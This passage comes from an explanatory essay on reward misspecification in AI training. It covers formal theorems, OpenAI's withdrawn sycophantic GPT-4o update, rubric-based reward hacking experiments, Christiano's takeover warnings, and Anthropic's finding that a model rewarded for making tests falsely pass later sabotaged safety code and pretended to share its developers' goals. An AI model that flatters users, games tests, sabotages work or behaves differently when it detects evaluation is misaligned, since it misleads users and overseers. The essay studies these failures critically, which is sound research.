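If both hold, a system that fully optimizes the reward ends up at or below any level of value we name, however low. This is true whichever *J* attributes the developers choose and whatever method the system uses to optimize.

The proof starts with the set of all possible worlds worth at least zero. One of these worlds has the highest reward in the set, because the set is closed and bounded. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly in that world frees resources to raise a mentioned one, which increases the reward. The new world is therefore outside the set, so it must be worth less than zero. A system that reaches the highest possible reward must also leave the set. The same argument works with a minimum of minus ten or minus a million instead of zero, as long as the minimum is low enough to allow the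 exchange.

Suppose a response has two attributes whose levels can't add up to more than 4, and an attribute at level *z* contributes 1 − 2⁻ᶻ to the total value. Both start at 2, for a total value of 1.5, and the reward scores only one of them. If the unscored attribute can fall no lower than 0, the total value ends at about 0.9. If it can fall to −2, the total value ends at about −2, and if it can fall to −4, at about −14.

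The theorem's condition on the floor is easy to overlook. The content example doesn't meet it, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as an instance of the theorem. The example limits the sum of the squared levels, so negative levels count against the limit just as positive ones do. Nothing therefore drives an attribute below zero, and the total never ends below 10. Austin's interviewer also has a floor, because the worst she can do is stop searching for vacancies, which makes her day worthless. An assistant that omits a useful warning may also do limited harm, but one that can delete a hospital's records while carrying out a task has a much lower floor.

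The condition on possible worlds can also fail. If calls and visits are equally valuable and take the same time, a system can exchange one for the other forever without any loss.

The theorem is compatible with Austin's finding that partial supervision can help, because it concerns where optimization ends, and the recommender did well early in optimization. The system in the theorem also has no internal motivation and nothing like a KL penalty to stop optimization early.

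Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to have the system keep every attribute missing from the reward at its starting value, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. With diversity and well-being fixed at 3 in the wasteful ranking, revenue and engagement can each rise to 6.4, for a total of 18.8 instead of 14.1. This is difficult because the system has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

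The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and reward the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. People should then stop the system. This works only if the system moves slowly enough for people to react, doesn't resist the changes, and doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

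In theory, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, people reward the most and the least important attribute, and the system leaves the others unchanged. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, one round could bring revenue and diversity to 5, and the next could do the same for engagement and well-being.

### Whether distortion is inevitable

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is a structural result of any limited evaluation and not a bug that developers can fix. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* qualities, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. A quality has a true weight *w*, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight *r*. The system behaves as if the weight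 were

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a covered quality, and (1 − λ)*w* for any other.

The number λ, between zero and one, describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behavior, as opposed to an internalized version of what the developer wants. The remainder, 1 − λ, corresponds to Austin's internal motivation. Wang and Huang's *distortion index* for a quality is the weight the system gives it divided by its true weight. Qualities outside the evaluation always have the lowest index, 1 − λ, and Wang and Huang prove that these qualities get less effort than would be best.

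Suppose tone and correctness matter equally for the medical assistant, and the effort budget is ten units. Effort *e* on either quality produces 2√*e* of it. The reward scores only tone, with a weight of 1.

| λ | Effort on tone | Effort on correctness | Value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

(The last row rounds the effort on correctness down from 0.02.)

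The proof compares each row with 8.9, the value that the best use of the same ten units would produce. Austin asked whether a scheme is better than none. Wang and Huang's model can't be used to answer this, because in it a system that ignored the evaluation would already use the whole budget perfectly, and nobody would have a reason to train it. If the untrained assistant instead used only six of its ten units, three on each quality, for a value of 6.9, training on tone alone would be an improvement unless λ exceeded about 0.9. So Wang and Huang's assumptions make distortion inevitable, but not dysfunction. Their formula for value is also a weighted sum, in which no quality is critical in Austin's sense. Losses could be much larger if a wrong answer were worthless however pleasant it sounded.

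They suggest computing the distortion index before releasing a system. Developers would list the qualities, ask experts how much each matters, and measure how strongly the reward model responds to each. With flattery, if the reward model overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, satisfaction would have the higher index. This seems useful for qualities that developers have thought of, but it can't detect problems with qualities missing from the list.

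The cutoff for the index should also depend on all the weights together. Wang and Huang set it at 1, stating that a covered quality gets too much effort above that value and too little below it. But with λ at 0.5 and a reward weight of 0.8, tone has an index of 0.9 and still receives 7.6 units of effort instead of the ideal 5, because correctness has an index of only 0.5. The correct cutoff in this case is about 0.73.

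One objection to the inevitability claim is that a single reward model can judge an answer as a whole. If its score gave every quality its true weight, a system that maximized the score would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of information and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled, but this confuses the number of scores with the qualities they respond to. The support engineer's score went wrong because it weighted qualities in the wrong proportions, and a real reward model will usually have that problem to some degree.

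The distortion does not grow without limit in Wang and Huang's own model, although they claim it does as systems gain tools such as web browsers and code editors. Each tool brings a new quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets are unlikely to keep up, and if they don't, the share of qualities they cover shrinks toward zero. The table assumes that one pair of tools in five needs a separate check, the budget covers 1.5 checks per tool, and all qualities matter equally. As before, λ is 0.5 and the reward weights are 1.

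| Tools | Qualities | Covered | Share covered | Loss compared with the best mix |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 150 | 14% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The loss is greatest when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, and disappears when it covers all or none of them. This is close to the popular summary of Austin's book, that one should measure everything or nothing. But it shouldn't reassure anyone about systems with a thousand tools, because the loss shrinks only because the system in the model has an internalized and perfectly balanced concern for every unchecked quality. Without that concern, the loss in the last row would be about 88 percent.

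Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a system might gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, so that greater capability would leave the developer worse off. They have only a partial proof.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward omits an attribute. Their reward can depend on every attribute and still represent what people want imperfectly. They ask how much information about people's wishes it must contain before a very capable system can safely maximize it. The results apply to rewards for outcomes, such as a cured patient, not to rewards for imitating people.

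They compare two ways of acting in ignorance. A robot with an untrained network for a brain will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world to suit it, and hardly any arrangement of the world is good for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two. With value on a scale from −1 to 1, let *v* be the threshold and *q* a number slightly above the average value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. Let *p* be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. A safe reward then needs at least

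(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about what people want. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for alternatives, since most safe outcomes that a designer could describe will turn out to be unattainable.

With *v* at 0.5, *q* at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues estimate terabytes for one safe future, multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula alone doesn't show that a safe reward is infeasible.

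Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But a reward model is useful because it can generalize, for instance from one deleted file to the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but the groups must still be unrelated to each other. They argue that the requirement would remain enormous because a group of similar outcomes may be no easier to attain than a single one.

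The paper extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem by showing that a reward can fail without omitting any attribute. Its comparison is also closer to Austin's, since the baseline is how well off people would have been with a system that had learned nothing. In practice, a language model has already learned a great deal before reward training, so this baseline isn't quite the actual starting point.

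A KL penalty also limits when the theorem applies. Marklund and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, however little information the reward is allowed to contain, some reward and some optimization strength above zero produce a better result than acting in ignorance. In the medical assistant example, value likewise rises at first and falls later. The proof requires only that, among actions that look equally good in ignorance, some sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't show whether a developer's actual reward model is one of the helpful ones, how large the gain would be, or when to stop optimizing.

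### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance for the next year alone closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

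According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training rewards systems for high scores and doesn't teach them to help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals people intended.

The formal results support that distinction, but they don't produce Christiano's probabilities, because none of them includes a date or an estimate of how likely its conditions are to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a fixed, incomplete reward can lead to unlimited harm if the system optimizes it completely and the neglected attributes can get bad enough. Wang and Huang's proven results concern wasted effort. Marklund and colleagues come closest to describing catastrophe, but they assume a system that knows its environment and maximizes its reward perfectly. They note that developers usually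 stop training early and then release a system that no longer learns. They leave open when such a system would act as if it were still maximizing a reward.

Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* distinguishes two dangers. The first is a slow catastrophe in which AI makes society ever better at getting what it can measure, at the expense of everything else. The second is a sudden breakdown, which happens because training produces systems that seek influence. Austin's model and its later adaptations to AI describe the slow danger fairly well. A takeover also requires a system that keeps pursuing some goal after training and resists correction, and these models either assume such a system or leave it out. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of AI models, but doesn't think any single current approach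 has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, observes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, although not fast enough for the higher stakes, and that reward hacking remains unsolved. But in another of the Toronto lectures, Christiano said that systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Developers would see better results on the measured qualities if the systems were really improving, but they would also see them under partial supervision. To tell the two apart, they have to check qualities that the training didn't reward, in situations that the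 system doesn't recognize as a test.

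## What happened when training rewards left something out

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but none of them tested for sycophancy.

A training reward can omit a quality that users need, weight qualities badly, or give credit for work that doesn't deserve it. Austin's account directly explains only the first of these problems. A developer who misjudges the cause of a failure may fix the wrong thing.

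### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data.

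Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from user ratings was informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety testing focused mainly on harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried it said it felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over its testers' doubts, and later called this the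 wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

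OpenAI's description of the training suggests that the weights were wrong, because the signal that discouraged sycophancy was still there but counted for less. OpenAI's first statement, as quoted in a 2025 thread on its community forum, is closer to describing an omission. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who rates an answer right after reading it can't yet know what will happen if they follow the advice. OpenAI's longer account gives no figures for the weights or for how sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

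The failure in testing was more clearly an omission, and Austin's account fits it well. The user trial made the omission harder to notice because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just started to reward, along with users' preferences between two answers and usage patterns. An employment office would make a similar mistake if it rewarded interviewers for holding interviews and then checked their work by counting interviews.

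### Quality that rises and then falls

Three years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had studied a related failure under controlled conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they asked how far developers can raise a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers.

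This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check the results.

One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means greater optimization strength. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality closely followed

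*d*(α − β*d*),

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the improvement reverses. The following table takes α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Beyond 147 answers, choosing from more of them makes the selected answer worse, even though its score keeps rising. If the formula continues to hold, the gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak, and after that users would be better off with an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

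For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was *d*(α − β log *d*). Under this formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't produce better answers at any given distance, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

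The decline came from errors in scoring, but random errors alone would probably not have caused it. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then quality rises on average by half as much as the score. It improves more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the reward model's errors in scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from, it will also give high scores to extremely long answers, and optimization will produce them. The researchers note that this resembles a reward that omits a relevant feature, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

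But the experiment can't test the omission that matters most in Austin's account. The small reward models learned from a judge whose ratings were defined as the complete and correct measure of quality. In real training, a reward model could predict the raters' choices perfectly and still fail to reward correctness if the raters ignored it. Gao and colleagues call this gap between what people choose and what they actually want the main limitation of their work.

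### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 6 billion in the original. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true quality each could achieve.

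The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from the fewest comparisons in the experiment to the most, a 500-fold increase, would raise the gain by only 40 percent. Another tenfold increase would add about 9 percent. The pattern held for reward models of three sizes, and approximately held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the comparisons.

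These results concern a reward model learning the right thing from too little data. If raters overlook correctness, a developer can't expect even this slow improvement in it, because every new comparison repeats the omission.

It also matters which answers the reward model misjudges. *Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on training with lists of criteria, argues that performance depends mainly on the reward's accuracy among the best answers, because optimization concentrates on them. A reward model could therefore rank most pairs of answers correctly and still lead to poor performance if it misjudges the best ones.

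An imperfect score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites theoretical work from 2025 in which quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

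### Rewards based on a list of criteria

Developers have recently begun to replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one question. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name three symptoms and recommend seeing a doctor. Another AI model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics look closer to full supervision because developers can see exactly what they are rewarding.

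Scores also rose and then fell in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). A model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent on a separate, difficult medical test after about 240 training steps. Its score then fell by about three points, while the proxy score, an imperfect stand-in for quality, kept rising to 72 percent. A model trained on science questions lost 22 points from a peak of 67.5. During the last third of training, both models earned around 95 percent or more of the possible reward on their training questions.

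In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the grader's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Three leading AI models from different companies then regraded the answers using the same rubrics. If the training grader had marked a criterion as met and all three models disagreed, the researchers counted it as a scoring error.

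With the weak grader, such errors made up 39 percent of newly earned credit on medical questions at first and 65 percent by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or made a loosely related statement.

With the weak grader, the model's score on HealthBench, an independent set of medical conversations, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, it rose to 0.319 and stayed close to that. The strong grader prevented the decline on this test, as one would expect if scoring errors had caused it.

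### The qualities that rubrics neglected

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to those of the starting model. Three AI judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7.

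| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The change in relevance differs slightly from the difference between the two scores because of rounding.)

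About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding something, such as a false statement. As a result, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easy to list what an answer should include but very hard to list every way it could mislead or ramble.

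Wang and Huang's theory predicts this result, and they give excessive length as an example. They also proposed an experiment to measure unscored qualities as a model gains more tools, but they did not run it.

The rubrics gave 3.6 percent of their weight to criteria that required the grader to check facts, so they did not omit correctness entirely. The pattern looks like distortion caused by an omission, but whether to call the cause an omission or a wrong weight is partly a matter of taste. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which aspects of quality that many criteria cover crowd out those that few cover.

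Comparing the two graders shows roughly how much damage came from scoring errors. On medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Better grading prevented more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining loss came from faults in the rubrics and the strong grader's own errors. These are single training runs, so the shares could easily differ in another experiment.

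By these ratings, the medical training was dysfunctional in the strict sense, because the measured score rose while the answers became worse than those of the model without that training. The studies of factories, nursing homes and clinics never established dysfunction in this sense.

The finding still depends on who judges the answers and how. The judges were AI models, not patients, and their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The same training raised the model's score on HealthBench, which suggests the opposite conclusion. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something, so it may share the training rubrics' fault and fail to detect it.

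### Adding the missing criteria

If leaving qualities out of the rubric caused the harm, adding them should fix it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision* with the same starting model and medical questions. They first rewarded only coverage, the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. They then added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that each part of the answer be necessary and that each claim be correct. In a separate run, they gave more weight to the existing criteria about things to avoid.

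| Reward | Coverage | Sentences both necessary and correct | Length in characters | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| One overall comparison with the starting model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
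| Coverage combined with a check of every sentence | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Neither repair to the rubric did much. The new criteria named the right qualities but measured them crudely, with one yes-or-no judgment for the whole answer. An answer with one error fails the correctness criterion just as an answer with ten does, so a model that cuts its errors from ten to one gets no extra reward on that criterion. The other criteria also diluted the effect of the two additions, since the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample contained about 26 criteria each.

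For the reward in the last row, a grader checks whether each sentence is necessary and correct. A formula then combines the share of good sentences with coverage, giving a low score if either is low. In Austin's terms, this makes both critical, because an answer with no good sentences earns nothing however much it covers. Training with a simple average, which doesn't have this property, also kept most sentences necessary and correct but led to less coverage. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the closer check, not from the formula.

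This supports Nehrlich's warning that people neglect whatever a manager measures badly. A rubric can mention every important quality and still provide only partial supervision if it measures some of them badly.

The overall comparison did almost as well, although it gave the model only one number: 1 if the grader preferred its answer to the starting model's, 0 if the grader preferred the starting model's, and 0.5 for a tie. That judgment took correctness and necessity into account, and it controlled both better than a detailed list that largely ignored them, though the model covered less of what the rubrics asked for. This result contrasts with Wang and Huang's argument that a single score leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled.

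The percentages in the last column need caution because they depend heavily on the judges' instructions, which Ryu and colleagues took from Mahmoud and colleagues. Under different instructions, one version of their reward won anywhere from 14 to 65 percent of comparisons, and another from 21 to 89 percent. The successful rewards also scored correctness and necessity directly, so training no longer left these qualities out. Safety is a better test because the sentence-by-sentence reward did not score it, and it still came out 1.67 points higher on the seven-point scale than with rewards for coverage. Rewarding accurate, necessary sentences apparently made the answers safer too, much as bonuses for British doctors coincided with improvements in care that earned no bonus.

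### Cheating that spread to other tasks

In all these experiments, the harm showed up in the same kind of answers that the training had rewarded. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that the harm can spread beyond that kind of answer.

The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which some of the cheats worked. The model earned a reward when its program passed a set of automatic tests, and it learned to make the tests report success without solving the problem.

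As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to those tests, in ways the training had not rewarded. It sometimes sabotaged code intended for AI safety research, went along with people who described harmful plans, and pretended to share its developers' goals. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act on its own.

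The original fault was a scoring error. The tests were supposed to check whether the program worked, but they gave credit to programs that didn't. As with Sears, one could say only in hindsight that the reward omitted honesty.

The spread to other tasks resembles the crowding out of internal motivation in people. In both cases, rewarding one activity changes behavior where nobody offers a reward. The meaning of the reward also seems to matter in both. A certificate reduced children's interest in drawing only if they had drawn to earn it. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

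The comparison with Austin's model fails when an AI model sabotages its users' work. In Austin's model, an agent who loses the motivation to serve the customer becomes indifferent at worst. That AI behaves as if its motivation were negative, so that it gains when its users lose.

The mechanism is probably different too. People seem to lose motivation when a reward for honest work makes them feel controlled, but the Anthropic researchers rewarded cheating. They propose that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so training that strengthened one also strengthened the others. Permission to cheat weakened that association. A closer human parallel would be an interviewer who gets away with destroying slips and then starts stealing from the office, but Blau's study and the crowding-out experiments don't show whether that happens.

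Anthropic has since said, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It added tests aimed directly at such behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehavior. OpenAI added its tests for sycophancy only after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, just as Blau's managers added indicators once they saw what had gone wrong.

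## Measuring more, optimizing less, or training values

In Austin's model, a principal whose reward scheme does harm can measure more of the work, reward it less strongly, use measurement only for information, or delegate. The rough equivalents for AI developers are to score more qualities, stop training earlier, keep some tests out of training, or try to train values that make a system behave well where nobody scores it.

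### Several scores in one reward

A reward model can give an answer several scores, for example one for correctness and another for tone. But training needs a single number, so developers have to combine the scores and face the same weighting problem the Air Force did with Ridgway's composite score.

When a reward has several parts, training may favor the easiest one. Developers who train a model on mathematics often add a score for a correct final answer to a score for using the required format. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can then focus too much on the format. A model that can't yet solve most of the problems can still learn to format its answers correctly, which earns half the points if both scores count equally.

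Some mixes of qualities can't be reached by any weighting of the scores. Suppose a medical assistant can write ten sentences, and the reward model separately scores its explanations of the diagnosis and the treatment. A good sentence about one subject earns 1 point on that score, while a vague sentence that touches on both earns 0.6 on each. Five good sentences about each subject earn 5 and 5, but ten vague sentences earn 6 and 6. Any reward that rises when both scores rise will be higher for the vague answer than for the one with five good sentences on each subject.

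In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study when several copies of the same model can get around such limits. If developers reward one copy only for the diagnosis and another only for the treatment, each copy does best by writing good sentences, and the developers can join the two answers. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide a job between two workers. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan set each copy's reward through its instructions instead of through training, and their experiment is a toy task of compiling reading lists. Dividing the job doesn't help with a quality that no score covers.

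### How rubric rewards are computed

Rubrics allow much finer scoring. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. A stronger AI model wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers, at an average of 7.5 criteria per question. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

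Σ*w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial, 3 for showing the steps, 3 for using the patient's figures, and 2 for interpreting one test result. It deducts 1 point from answers that recommend the full dose without mentioning the risk.

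An answer that applies the formula to the patient's figures and then recommends all 780 would earn 8 of the 22 points and lose 1, for a score of 32 percent. A one-line answer that recommends the safe dose would earn 5 points, or 23 percent, so training on these weights would favor the dangerous answer. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used simpler weights: 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights, the safe answer would score 36 percent and the dangerous one 32 percent.

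They also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked best. Compared with a grader that had no rubric, this method improved the trained model's results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the smaller gain on the science test is more independent evidence.

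Much of the benefit may have come from the reference answers rather than the lists. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, training with an unaided grader gave a score of 23.9 percent. A grader that compared each answer with a reference answer raised this to 31.7, and rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9, so having a good answer to compare with accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Rubrics that an AI model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave only 32.0.

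### Gains on the list and losses off it

Later experiments tested how this kind of training affects qualities that the rubric neglects. After training with a strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model gave more complete but less accurate answers. It met 42.5 percent of the criteria that required the answer to include certain content, up from 27.6 percent. On criteria that required the grader to verify a fact or check that something was absent, its score fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

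*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger loss. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then had an AI model grade its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set, written for each individual question, measured *coverage*. The second measured *appropriateness* using criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care. The researchers kept this second set out of training.

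| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups with new wording and added conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In reply to a message that said only that a baby had a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

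The paper attributes the problem to adding scores together. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the total as a correct decision to send someone to the hospital, and it is far easier to produce. The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the starting model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

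Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For example, suppose six equally weighted criteria form two groups of three. In one group, the model makes the right emergency decision 20 percent of the time and meets each of the two easy criteria 90 percent of the time, with all three outcomes independent. If the reward adds up credit for each criterion separately, improving on any criterion by 10 percentage points adds 1.7 points to the reward. If credit is given by group, the same improvement adds 0.9 points for an easy criterion and 4.1 for the emergency decision. In Austin's terms, each criterion has become critical to its group.

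Groups of criteria can be too large. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the batches of answers to the same question had the same reward for every answer, so the model learned nothing from them.

The best version recovered only 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. It still adds up points across groups, so long answers still earn more. Omissions from the rubrics probably explain part of the remaining loss, since no criterion in the original rubrics forbids burying the main advice under other material. But they don't explain the whole loss, because the same criteria did less harm when the researchers combined them differently.

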